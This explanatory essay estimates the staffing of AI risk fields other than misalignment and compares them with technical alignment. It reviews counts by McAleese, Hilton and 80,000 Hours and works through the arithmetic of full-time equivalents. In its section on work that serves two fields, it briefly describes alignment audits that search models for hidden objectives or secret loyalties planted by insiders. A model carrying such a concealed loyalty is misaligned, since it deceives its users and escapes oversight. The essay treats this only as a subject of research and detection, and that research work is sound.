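# How many people and how much money go to AI problems other than misalignment

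## What the estimates count and where the boundaries fall

Research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence has concentrated on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Technical alignment research tries to make systems pursue the intended goals, or to detect and contain them when they do not. Some problems would remain even if it fully succeeded. A small group could use perfectly obedient AI systems to take over a country. The systems might have interests that matter morally. People who get their news and advice from machines could lose the ability to reason together. Nobody has settled who should own what, or hold which rights, once machines can do most human work. Several people and organisations have tried to count the people and money devoted to these problems, mostly to argue that the problems get too little of both.

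Neel Nanda has a typical job in technical alignment. He leads the Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the numbers inside a neural network combine to produce its behaviour. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours tells his story as an example in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, and explains that interpretability might one day show when a system is lying or what goals it really has.

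"Non-misalignment work" covers harms or losses from advanced AI that could occur even if the systems were aligned. It includes four fields.

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group using AI to gain or keep control over decisions that many people now share. Tom Davidson studies it at Forethought, a research group in Oxford. He wrote a paper on AI-enabled coups with Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, and Hadshar puts it first on the reading list in *Extreme power concentration*, her profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours.

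AI welfare, also known as the study of digital minds, asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and how to treat them if so. Robert Long does research of this kind. He and Ethan Perez have proposed ways to test whether a model can report accurately on its own internal states, work that 80,000 Hours, in *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, singles out as promising. (Until someone can run such a test, a chatbot's claim to be suffering is weak evidence either way.)

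AI epistemics is work on how AI damages or improves people's ability to know, reason and decide together. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, writes about using language models for forecasting. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* lists him among the earlier authors on the subject.

Post-AGI governance deals with institutions, rights and the allocation of resources in a world with AI at or above human level. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn the wide range of tasks a human can. The philosopher William MacAskill, who set up Forethought, works on this. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, he offers Intelsat, the US-led multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, as a model for governing a project to build superintelligence. Intelsat began under interim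 agreements. Talks on definitive agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. MacAskill thinks the temporary start helped persuade other countries to join, and he wants new AI institutions to expire unless reauthorised.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives two reasons not to wait until alignment is solved and then have aligned AI handle the other problems. Some of them will arrive before any aligned superintelligence does, and some remedies work only in advance. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to get from people who do not yet know which of them will hold it.

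### Who counts, and what for

Some people divide their week between fields, so careful estimates use full-time equivalents (FTEs) instead of headcounts. One FTE is one person's full working time, so five researchers who each give one day a week to AI welfare make one FTE.

The totals help judge neglectedness, which here means how few resources a problem receives and is taken as a sign of how much one more unit would achieve. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2020) sets out three definitions in use. Under the first, a cause is neglected if more resources would lead to more promising projects; under the second, if you care about it much more than the rest of society does; and under the third, if few people or dollars now go to it. A headcount can directly measure only the third.

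Much of the counting comes from 80,000 Hours, which aims to tell graduates where one more career would do the most good, and weighs a problem's neglectedness together with its scale and solvability. Its estimates are only as precise as that purpose requires. For *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) spent about two days counting the people working to prevent AI catastrophes that could end civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. His total was a third higher than the organisation's previous one, but he did not think the difference changed its career advice, and he doubted that spending longer on the count would have changed it.

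Hilton drew on counts by Gavin Leech and Stephen McAleese. Estimates like theirs circulate on the forums of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited time and money, and readers correct them in the comments. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter asked whether anyone had broken the workforce down by type of risk, such as misalignment or misuse.

Funders matter mainly for the dollar figures, which people can estimate by adding up announced grant rounds. For power concentration, Hadshar knew of only one public round. The organizations that advise people on careers, fund the work and employ researchers also overlap. In *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours names the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving both as its own largest funder and as a place where readers might research that problem. People who estimate the size of these fields often know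 the people in them, and in some cases work in them, though this is no reason to discard the numbers.

As for rough size, 80,000 Hours puts alignment and control at about 1,000 people and many of the other AI risks in the tens.

### How wide to draw the subject

Hadshar counts only people who work on extreme concentration of power driven by AI. That number is tiny compared with everyone who works against concentrated power, including competition lawyers, election monitors and investigative journalists. She acknowledges that a lot of what happens in governments, the legal system, academia and civil society helps keep power spread out.

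There is a good case for Hadshar's narrow boundary. A competition lawyer who works on current mergers is not looking for an AI model that someone has secretly trained to obey them, and if nobody else is looking either, her work offers little protection against that threat. But Hadshar also lists reasons why power might stay distributed, and one is that voters, civil society, the press and regulators will fight to keep the power they have. Anyone who puts much weight on that reason is relying on work that the narrow count omits, and should count at least some of it.

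Mainstream work on AI and democracy falls on this line. For example, a lawyer who drafts protections for whistleblowers at AI companies may have an ordinary interest in employment law and no view about superintelligence, yet Hadshar includes such protections among the policies that would make a power grab harder. A political scientist who measures how chatbots sway voters is also hard to classify. Someone counting this work could ask whether it would still be useful in a world with human-level AI. The whistleblower law probably would, and the voter study might, if its results carry over to much stronger systems. Sensible people will answer differently, because the question requires a judgement about the future of the work.

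The same problem is larger for AI governance staff. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI governance has never been only about misalignment. About a quarter of the people in Hilton's count worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. A later author who compares technical alignment with four small specialist fields can leave these people out entirely, though they surely spend some of their time on who controls AI and under what rules.

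Whether misinformation research counts as work on an AI problem depends on which mechanism the field is about. Forethought's *Project ideas* describes an unusual worry. Until now, people and groups have partly needed accurate beliefs to gain influence, because those who misread the world tended to lose. If AI systems come to make all the decisions, people's own beliefs could become less accurate without reducing their influence. Research that traces false stories on social media does very little to address this problem. It counts under Hadshar's wider account of how AI could interfere with public understanding, which includes deepfakes, bots that pose as people, personalised lobbying, and AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them. She notes that some of this is already happening.

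The constructive half of AI epistemics also has unclear boundaries. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi 2025) calls for more people to build AI tools that help with clear thinking and coordination, but companies also build such tools for profit. Forethought offers guidelines for avoiding projects that commercial interests would swamp, which implies that a lot of commercial work is similar. A strict reading of neglectedness would count that work whatever its motive, since a forecasting tool built for profit works just as well.

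The forum post *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes an even narrower count, of the people or dollars behind a particular solution rather than a whole problem. This helps someone choosing a project, because a field can have a thousand lawyers and very few people checking models for secret loyalties. The method has a flaw as a way to rank fields, because nearly every part of any field, including technical alignment, will look neglected if the parts are small enough.

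A comparison between two fields has to define both equally broadly. The narrow count of technical alignment also leaves out a great many people, including AI company staff who train products to follow instructions and to stop giving answers that users hate. In a broad sense, they are working to make AI systems pursue intended goals. Comparing a broad count of alignment with a narrow count of work on power concentration would produce an enormous gap, mostly because of the definitions.

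### What people call themselves

Even after the subject is defined, whoever is counting has to decide whether a given person works on it. They can go by what the person or the employer says, or by what the work contains.

Counting the staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on alignment or on digital minds is quick, but it can misclassify their work. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group would be filed under alignment because of its name, yet it led the work on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people might lose control over the economy, politics and culture bit by bit, as competition pushes them to hand decisions to AI. In this scenario the systems follow human directions and nobody schemes, so a count by content would put at least this part of the group's work among the non-misalignment fields. It is unclear which field it belongs to. Hadshar treats gradual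 disempowerment as overlapping heavily with power concentration but separate from it, since it can end with AI systems and no humans in charge. 80,000 Hours gives it its own profile and acknowledges that people disagree about how it relates to alignment.

Classifying work by its content needs a further rule, because nearly all research on AI is useful for something else. Hilton left out machine-learning engineers who build systems that might serve safety research but whose main purpose lies elsewhere. The same rule would keep Nanda's interpretability team out of the AI welfare count. 80,000 Hours thinks interpretability may help to establish whether a system has moral status, but says that researchers have mostly studied model behaviour. If possible usefulness were enough, the whole team would be included, and the AI welfare count would grow severalfold even though nobody's work had changed.

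Main purpose seems to me-free counters the safer rule, but it understates what a small field can borrow from a large one.

### Work that serves two fields

Alignment audits are the hardest work to classify. An auditor checks a finished model for objectives that its official description leaves out. She can test its behaviour in a wide range of staged situations, examine its internal workings with interpretability tools, and search the training data for anything odd. A hidden objective might have arisen by accident in training, which is misalignment, or an executive, a government or a spy might have put it there so that the model secretly serves them while appearing to serve everyone. Hadshar recommends audits because they make it harder for both humans and AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives.

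Finding a hidden objective takes largely the same technical work whether it arose by accident or the head of the company planted it. A company wants its auditor to find an accidental objective, but if the head of the company planted it, an auditor on the company's payroll may never get the access she needs. Hadshar gives limited access as one reason secret loyalties could be hard to detect. Working out how outsiders can get that access therefore helps address power concentration in a way that ordinary alignment research does not.

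Which field the auditors are assigned to can change a result substantially. Estimates are usually summarized as a staffing ratio, the number of people in technical alignment divided by the number in a given non-misalignment field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work in alignment, including 50 auditors, and 30 other people work on power concentration. The ratio is about 33 if the auditors count only toward alignment, 12.5 if they count fully in both fields, and about 18 if each auditor's time is split evenly. The alignment total hardly changes, but the smaller field's total can more than double, so the treatment of dual-purpose work can decide the result for small fields.

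Model specifications spread across even more fields. These documents set out how an AI system should behave, and developers train the system to follow them. Strictly, technical alignment means getting a system to pursue the intended goals, while writing a specification means deciding what those goals are. MacAskill nevertheless calls this kind of work "AI value-alignment". In an afternoon, one author could write clauses that belong to several fields. A clause that forbids the model to help with a coup belongs to power concentration, and Hadshar suggests attacking draft specifications to test whether such clauses hold. A clause against flattering the user belongs to AI epistemics. A clause about what the model should say when someone asks if it is conscious bears on AI welfare.

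### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

Hadshar says that only some of the people working on AI-enabled power concentration do so full time. The gap between headcount and full-time equivalents tends to be wide in young fields, where people come from neighbouring ones. A headcount by field could also count the same person two or three times. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, works at Redwood Research, a technical alignment laboratory, but has also proposed practices for protecting AI welfare and written on how to prevent gradual disempowerment. Hadshar herself has contributed to the literature on power concentration and, through the Intelsat work with MacAskill, to post-AGI governance. The same problem arises on a larger scale with organisations. Forethought publishes on power concentration, epistemics and governance, and Hadshar's list of organisations interested in power concentration includes both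 Redwood and Apollo Research, another technical laboratory.

Hilton counted only time spent directly on the problem. He excluded people still training for the field and people working on neighbouring problems. He named epistemics as one of those neighbouring problems, so his total excludes one of the four non-misalignment fields by design. He estimated complementary roles separately and with great uncertainty; adding them would have roughly tripled the total. Whether to add them depends on what the number is for, because an organisation needs operations staff to run, but hiring more of them does not add the same number of researchers.

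The number of people working on AI welfare depends heavily on what the field is taken to include. 80,000 Hours says that only a handful of people work on how society should treat digital minds, whether as tools, as holders of rights or as something in between. Its 2024 estimate for all the most consequential questions about the moral status of AI is a few dozen. Including consciousness science would raise the count further. That is reasonable, because any verdict about machines will rely on theories built from human and animal minds. A 2023 report that assessed AI systems against properties that could indicate consciousness had 19 authors, among them neuroscientists and cognitive scientists. At one annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, 166 attendees answered a survey that asked, among other things, whether machines could be conscious.

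If a handful means five people, those 166 alone make the broad count 33 times the narrow one. If the narrow count is a few dozen, say 36, they make the broad count between four and five times as large, and a factor of ten would require 360 people. The 166 come from one conference in one discipline and are almost half of that 360, without counting philosophers of mind or the biologists who study whether insects feel pain.

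The figure of 166 counts people rather than full-time equivalents (FTEs), and answering a question about machines is very different from working on it. If each person spent a twentieth of the working year on AI, a guess used only for illustration, the whole group would amount to about eight FTEs, close to the handful that the broad count started from.

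## Counting the people who work on technical alignment

Each staffing ratio divides the number of people in technical alignment by the number in one of four smaller fields, so an error in the alignment count changes every ratio. 80,000 Hours takes its current figure from Stephen McAleese, who counted the people in the field in 2022 and again in September 2025. He published his list organisation by organisation, so anyone can check it.

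### How McAleese made his list

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) looked for organisations that work on AI safety using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that browses the web and writes a report on what it finds. He then visited the organisations' websites himself. He estimated how many FTEs each organisation had from its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their bylines. He told a reader that each number was "an intuitive guess based on this information". He also recorded each organisation's founding year and category. For example, he listed METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, as founded in 2023, in the category "evals", with 31 FTEs. He then totalled the FTEs for each year since 2010 and fitted a growth curve to the totals.

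He kept separate lists for technical research and for non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. In the first version of the post, he counted 620 FTEs at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones, compared with about 300 and 100 in his 2022 post. After corrections, the figures are 604 and 500. The curve for technical FTEs rises by 21% a year.

In 2022 he also gave a low and a high figure for each organisation. He estimated that there were 277 technical researchers, which he rounded to 300, with a range of 99 to 558. The 2025 tables have one number per organisation and no ranges, though he was still guessing from public pages.

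### Adding up the rows

In the first version, the technical table listed Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, twice, at 10 and at 40 FTEs. The rows added up to 649, but the printed total was 645. When a reader asked about the duplicate, McAleese replaced both entries with a single one of 30. The rows now add up to 629, which agrees with his text, but the printed total is still 645. Subtracting 25 for three groups whose technical work he marks as ending in 2024 leaves the 604. (One of the three, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is also in the non-technical table, as an advocacy group with five FTEs.) The rows of the non-technical table add up to the printed 489, but the text now gives 500 FTEs at 49 organisations, and the table has only 45 organisations.

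These slips hardly matter, since they change the technical total by about 3%. The figures for Apart are more of a concern, because somebody who had looked at the organisation's public pages entered it as 10, 40 and then 30. There's no reason to think the other entries are much more reliable. Rough guesses can still add up to a decent total if they are too high about as often as too low, but several comments on the post suggest that the guesses for technical organisations tend to be too low.

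### What the growth rate rests on

McAleese knows roughly how big each organisation is now and when it began, but not how big it was in between, so his 2025 model assigns each one its present size for every year since it began. Google DeepMind dates from 2010 and has 30 FTEs in the table, so the model counts 30 people doing technical safety research there that year. For 2015 the rows add up to 56 FTEs, more than half of them at DeepMind. A reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

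Inflating the headcount for early years makes growth look slower. In his 2022 post, he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero, and found growth of 28% a year since 2000. One reader compared the newer figure of 21% with the expansion of the AI companies and concluded that safety research was growing more slowly than research on making AI more capable, which he put at perhaps 30 to 40% a year. The reader may be right, but a good part of that gap could come from the assumption that inflates the early years.

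Another reader noticed that the totals for past years were higher in the second post than in the first. McAleese's estimate for 2016, for example, rose from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The reader suspected that he keeps finding people who had already been in the field for years, in which case the present count might also be too low, and the true number one and a half to two times as large. The 2016 figures don't really support this. Of the 108 FTEs in the table for that year, 104 are at organisations that were already on the 2022 list. Nearly all of the increase seems to come from a change in the model, which McAleese gave as one reason for the higher numbers. He now counts those organisations as if they had already been their present size in 2016.

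The increase since 2022 is better supported. The table lists 243 FTEs at organisations founded in 2023 or later, which did not exist when McAleese made the 2022 count. The largest is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50. Some of the staff will have moved from older groups, so not all 243 are new to the field. The 2022 total also included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and doctoral students. The 2025 table has no row for them, although it lists two individuals and more university groups than before. On balance, a doubling in three years, or 26% a year, looks about right.

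### The large AI companies

McAleese counts 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Together, these three companies, which are among those building the most advanced systems, have 85 FTEs, or 14% of the active technical total. The figures surprised readers, one of whom thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that he had used the companies' research agendas and publications, and had counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Nanda's. He accepted that he could be underestimating the companies because they had grown so fast, and that including staff who only sometimes work on safety might add a lot.

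The best outside evidence comes from a newspaper column by Parmy Olson, who writes about technology. She asked the companies how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to tell her. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for her. It found 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people who make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The figures are from the version of her column that Mint published as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*.

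Glass.ai used a definition much broader than alignment. It included security work and efforts to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, Glass.ai also counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who take part in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low. Anthropic said that 119 materially understated the number of its people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because all its key teams do safety work. None of the three companies gave its own figure.

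Counting all 373 as technical alignment, instead of McAleese's 85, would raise his total from 604 to 892. That is surely too many, given how many kinds of work Glass.ai included. But Glass.ai found three times as many people at Anthropic as McAleese did, and its definition may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic has an interest in a high number, so its complaint is weak evidence unless it publishes its own count. The true figure for the companies is probably between 85 and 373, and outsiders can't narrow it much further from public pages.

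Counting the members of named safety teams doesn't help much. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could pose severe or catastrophic risks, and had moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to its head of safety. If the newspaper's account is right, a count by team name would omit the whole team even if most of its members were still doing the same work.

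Researchers also leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former OpenAI researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff who worked on AGI safety had left. In the autumn of 2026, the company fired three more safety and alignment researchers, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI cited a breach of trust, but the researchers dispute its account. If OpenAI had only the 15 people in McAleese's table, it would have dismissed a fifth of them in one week.

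### Safety organisations and safety work

A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, commented that it had about 18 technical FTEs. By that count, McAleese's 2022 estimate of 25 was too high and his current estimate of 10 is too low.

The same commenter's larger objection was that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations, while plenty of safety research happens elsewhere. A university researcher might spend all her time on alignment methods but call herself a language-model researcher and belong to no organisation on the list. The list also left out many Chinese groups, including some that openly describe themselves as working on AI safety, and American university initiatives under the name "responsible AI". Not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but the commenter expected the omissions to outweigh this. McAleese agreed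 that he was using the staff of these organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

The objection is strong. A reader of Hilton's earlier count had already complained that it left out many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from that of the people it included. Nobody has a good way to count the researchers it left out.

McAleese's non-technical count, by contrast, is probably too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that the centre's 25 FTEs cover a very broad range of AI ethics, governance and humanities topics. He thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged in a count focused on the most transformative forms of AI, which would reduce the entry to about six. He expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which McAleese lists at 15. McAleese said he could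 lower the Leverhulme figure. Because he probably counts too few people in technical work and too many in governance, his combined total of about 1,100 may be more accurate than either count alone.

The technical list also includes work that isn't strictly alignment. When a reader asked whether the analysis was limited to misalignment, McAleese replied that the technical organisations dealt with a variety of risks, including misuse. The three groups in the "evals" category, METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, have 100 FTEs between them, and an evaluation may test whether a model would help a criminal as well as whether it has goals of its own. Five smaller groups with 21 FTEs work on AI security. A two-person group studies lock-in, the risk that some bad state of affairs becomes permanent, and would move to another field if the tables were sorted by subject. Removing all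 123 of these people would leave 481, but that would exclude too many, since looking for misalignment is a large part of Apollo's work.

### How other people got their numbers

Hilton made the first 80,000 Hours estimate in 2022. He put the total at about 300 people, with a 90% interval of about 100 to 1,500, and estimated that two-thirds of them did technical research. He drew on AI Watch, a database of people and the positions they hold in the field. His count was strict and excluded the time he himself spent writing about the problem.

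He warned that the database might count people twice or include people who had left. AI Watch has since grown to 9,061 positions, 6,172 of them with no known end date, so a researcher who changed careers years ago can look like current staff. Many people also hold more than one position over time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, appears under ten organisations.

Other figures from that period were rougher still. Todd estimated 100 technical researchers in 2022 by multiplying about ten safety groups by about ten people each. He later raised the estimate to 300, explaining that the first had been off the top of his head and had missed a year of growth.

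In December 2022 Hilton replaced his 300 with 400, and he explained the new method in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. He estimated the technical workforce in three ways:

- Going through AI Watch one organisation at a time gave a mean of 196 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 76 to 536.
- Adapting Leech's estimate gave 580, with an interval of 125 to 1,848. This one included a share of academic computer science.
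- Adapting McAleese's 2022 count gave 267, with an interval of 110 to 552.

He combined the three estimates by taking their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. This suits estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two or three, because one very high figure raises the geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average. Here the geometric mean is 312, and the ordinary average would be 348. His estimates for governance and strategy were 151, 100 and 81, which have a geometric mean of 107. The two geometric means add up to 419, which he reported as about 400.

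To estimate the uncertainty, he assumed that each estimate followed a roughly lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be double the central figure as half of it. His combined interval of 200 to 1,000 is much narrower than his earlier one, and perhaps too narrow, because all three estimates relied at least partly on lists of the same well-known organisations. A group missing from one list could easily be missing from the others. The estimate that tried to include academia, for which nobody has a list, has the widest interval.

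The 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on alignment and control at about 1,000. (Control means safeguards that limit the damage if a system turns out to be misaligned.) According to a note in the guide, this figure comes from adding McAleese's 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents. It therefore includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI, who don't research alignment or control. On the guide's own evidence, the number should be about 600, the technical portion. Compared with a field of 30 people, the staffing ratio then falls from about 33 to 1 to 20 to 1.

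| Source | Date | Who is in the count | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton | 2022 | Direct work on existential risk from AI, technical and other | 300 |
| Hilton, revised | December 2022 | The same | 400 |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Staff of technical safety organisations | 604 |
| McAleese | September 2025 | Staff of non-technical safety organisations | 500 |
| Mint | March 2026 | Safety staff of four AI companies, broadly defined | 373 |
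| 80,000 Hours | 2026 | McAleese's two groups together, rounded | 1,000 |

Hilton's two figures, 300 and 400, describe the same field in the same year. He said the change reflected a better estimate and no notable change in the number of researchers, so the whole difference is due to guesswork. Most of the difference between Hilton's 312 technical researchers and McAleese's 604 comes from three years of growth. The increase from 604 to 1,000 is purely a matter of definition, since 80,000 Hours added governance staff.

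Noah Birnbaum put the number of people in AI safety at "a few thousand" in January 2026, four months after McAleese's post put it at 1,100. Growth can't explain the difference, because at McAleese's own growth rates the field would have added fewer than 100 people in that time. A count could reach a few thousand by including academics without a safety affiliation, trainees, support staff and product-safety teams at the companies. That would reasonably describe a broad field, but it wouldn't be comparable with a narrow count of people working on AI welfare.

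A reasonable central estimate is that about 600 people worked on technical alignment at recognisable safety organisations in late 2025. More plausible staffing numbers for the companies would raise that to perhaps 700 or 800, not counting university researchers without a safety affiliation. If the field grew by 21 to 26% a year, McAleese's total of 604 would reach roughly 730 to 760 by September 2026. Comparing the 604 with a 2026 count of another field would therefore understate the ratio of people in technical alignment to people in that field by about a fifth.

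## Counting the people who work on power concentration and AI welfare

Most published headcounts for power concentration and AI welfare are insiders' impressions. Someone who knows the field says how many people they are aware of, usually in round terms such as "a few dozen", and usually in a document mainly about something else. None of these headcounts is based on an organisation-by-organisation list like McAleese's.

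This works better than it sounds in a small field. A person who has spent two years on a subject that forty people study has probably met or read most of them and could list their names. She knows which staff at a broad organisation really work on the subject, which McAleese had to guess from team pages. She may also know about unpublished work. This matters for power concentration because Hadshar warns that detailed accounts of how a small group could seize power might give ideas to people who want it. A researcher who takes the warning seriously will keep some of her work off the internet, so an outsider who counts bylines will miss it. The method becomes less reliable as a field grows. Todd's first figure for technical alignment, 100 people, was close to an impression of this kind, and he later tripled it.

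An insider's count also depends on whom the insider meets. Philosophers who go to workshops in Berkeley and New York know the other attendees, but they are less likely to know the people who attended a March 2026 conference in Shenzhen. The World Academy for Artificial Consciousness held that conference, which covered legal governance and ethical norms, according to the June 2026 issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter. Because insiders can't count people they don't know about, their figure is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Other people can't check whether it includes researchers who have left or those who spend one afternoon a month on the subject. A field could also double in size and still be described as "a few dozen" people, since the phrase fits both 25 and 60.

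People also pass such numbers on by word of mouth. To compare AI welfare with insect welfare, Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, used a figure of 10 to 15 full-time people for insects. He reported that someone had given him the figure and that he didn't know how accurate it was. People who quote it later may leave out that caveat.

### Power concentration

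In her 2025 profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar wrote that the organisation knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, with fewer still working on it full time. She didn't list them, but the profile contains enough information to put together a rough list.

She names six organisations in a footnote: Forethought, the technical laboratories Apollo and Redwood, the Institute for Law & AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. These are organisations that have researched the subject in the past or that 80,000 Hours knows to be interested in it, so counting all their staff would greatly overestimate how many people work on it. Most people at Apollo and Redwood belong in the alignment count.

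Her reading list is a better place to start. It names 19 people, and four of the entries have further authors she doesn't name. Nine of the 19 appear under the headings about how power might become concentrated, through power grabs or economic dominance. They include Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar herself, for the paper on coups, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote about how governments could lose their economic reasons to look after citizens once AI companies provide most of the revenue. The other ten appear only for work on how bad the outcome would be or how to prevent it. Cullen O'Keefe, for example, is there for a paper on designing AI agents that obey the law, and Samuel Marks for one on auditing models for hidden objectives. Much of their work would fit at least as well in another field.

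The list has no heading for what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is going on and organise against it. She considers it one of the three main routes to concentrated power, and the least studied. Of the few dozen people who work on power concentration, very few may therefore work on epistemic interference.

A 2026 version of the list would need to add at least Stead and Hobbs, who say they are at the beginning of their work in the area. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, they define the extreme case as one in which AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower most people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

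That makes 21 people, plus the unnamed co-authors, before anyone has looked through the staff of the six organisations. Hadshar's headcount holds up.

It is much harder to say how many full-time equivalents the headcount represents, because even the most visible people in the field divide their time:

- Davidson gives two main themes for his recent research. One is AI-enabled coups, and the other is how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The 2026 articles on Forethought's page *Tom Davidson* include one on how to design AI behaviour and one on whether a shortage of data would slow down an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors.
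- Forethought's page *Rose Hadshar* has at least five papers by her from March to May 2025. One is about coups. Others deal with rapid industrial growth, types of intelligence explosion, and the physical limits to AI progress.
- Finnveden, the third author of the coups paper, has also written about the sentience and rights of digital minds.
- Greenblatt, who is also on the reading list, works mainly on technical alignment.

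Forethought as a whole spreads its work just as widely. On the page *Forethought* on the website of MATS, a programme that pairs trainee researchers with mentors, the group describes itself as a small research organisation and lists six topics of interest, including power concentration, space governance and deals with AI systems.

The total is much smaller when counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). If Davidson splits his time evenly between his two themes, and Hadshar divided hers that spring in proportion to her papers on each topic, together they made up 0.7 of an FTE. This estimate is crude because paper titles are a poor measure of hours, and Hadshar's share for all of 2025 must have been higher, since she went on to write the 80,000 Hours profile. But they wrote the field's best-known paper with one other person, and most people on the list probably give the subject less time than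 they do.

This estimate assumes that "a few dozen" means 36 people and that those who aren't full time spend one day a week on the subject. The field then has about 10 FTEs if a tenth of them are full time, 17 if a third are, and 22 if half are. These fractions are not based on data, but Hadshar's remark that even fewer people work on it full time rules out the highest ones. Between 10 and 25 FTEs seems a fair reading of her figure for late 2025.

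Nobody has really checked that figure independently. Hadshar works at Forethought, which has published much of the research she cites. Forethought told potential donors, in an account of its achievements, that 80,000 Hours had called its research one of the main influences on the new problem ranking, which puts extreme power concentration second. Stead and Hobbs also say that relatively few organisations work on the subject, but they thank Hadshar for comments on their drafts, so their agreement adds little evidence. A small field is a good argument for funding Forethought, so a reader might reasonably trust the number a little less. However, Hadshar could have made the field look smaller by counting only full-time staff, and she led with the wider count instead.

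The field had probably grown by late 2026, though there doesn't seem to be a newer headcount. In August Forethought had a standing invitation for people interested in working on extreme power concentration, separate from its general one. This doesn't show that it hired anyone, but it suggests that it planned to keep working on the subject. The subject also drew attention because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits that Anthropic wanted to put on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Stead and Hobbs describe the dispute as a warning shot. Two new authors and an open invitation are too little evidence to estimate a growth rate or to put the field above a few dozen people.

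### Three estimates for AI welfare

AI welfare has more published figures. As of early 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" who worked on the moral status of digital minds and focused on the most impactful questions. The estimate wasn't limited to full-time work, and it depended on a judgement about which questions matter most. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that many academic fields study related questions.

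The second figure comes from a funder. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy and two partners invited applications for fellowships and projects on the possible sentience of AI systems. Zach Freitas-Groff, who announced the call, wrote that only a few dozen people were working full time on these questions, and gave this as one of his reasons for working on them. By his account he is one of the few grantmakers in the area, so he is well placed to know who works in it. But he was also trying to persuade people to join the field, and a low number helps with that. He published the figure before the deadline, and the applications that arrived afterwards would have been a much better basis for a count.

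In January 2026 Birnbaum put the number at "likely fewer than 50 full-time workers". He rated his confidence in the post as medium and wrote that he was not an expert. His list of open questions included how many people were actually working in the area and how fast it was growing.

The figures are too loosely worded to establish whether the workforce grew between 2024 and 2025. Taken literally, they suggest growth from a few dozen people, full-time or part-time, to a few dozen full-time people. If a third of the first group had been full time, the full-time workforce would have tripled. But 80,000 Hours may have meant mostly full-time people, and Freitas-Groff may have been using a phrase that everyone in the field already used.

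The estimates aren't independent of one another either. Birnbaum based his post on reading and conversations, especially at a conference that the non-profit Eleos AI held in Berkeley in November 2025. He recommends the 80,000 Hours profile. Longview funds the field he was asking about, so he probably talked to people who know its work or hope for its money. All three estimates draw on the same circle of people, though there is no evidence that anyone copied a number.

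Because the three estimates roughly agree, it is unlikely that the recognised field had as few as 10 people or as many as 200. But all three cover the same field, so there could be a second group of similar size outside it, among lawyers who follow the American state bills on AI personhood, psychologists who study how people react to chatbots, or company staff who seldom publish.

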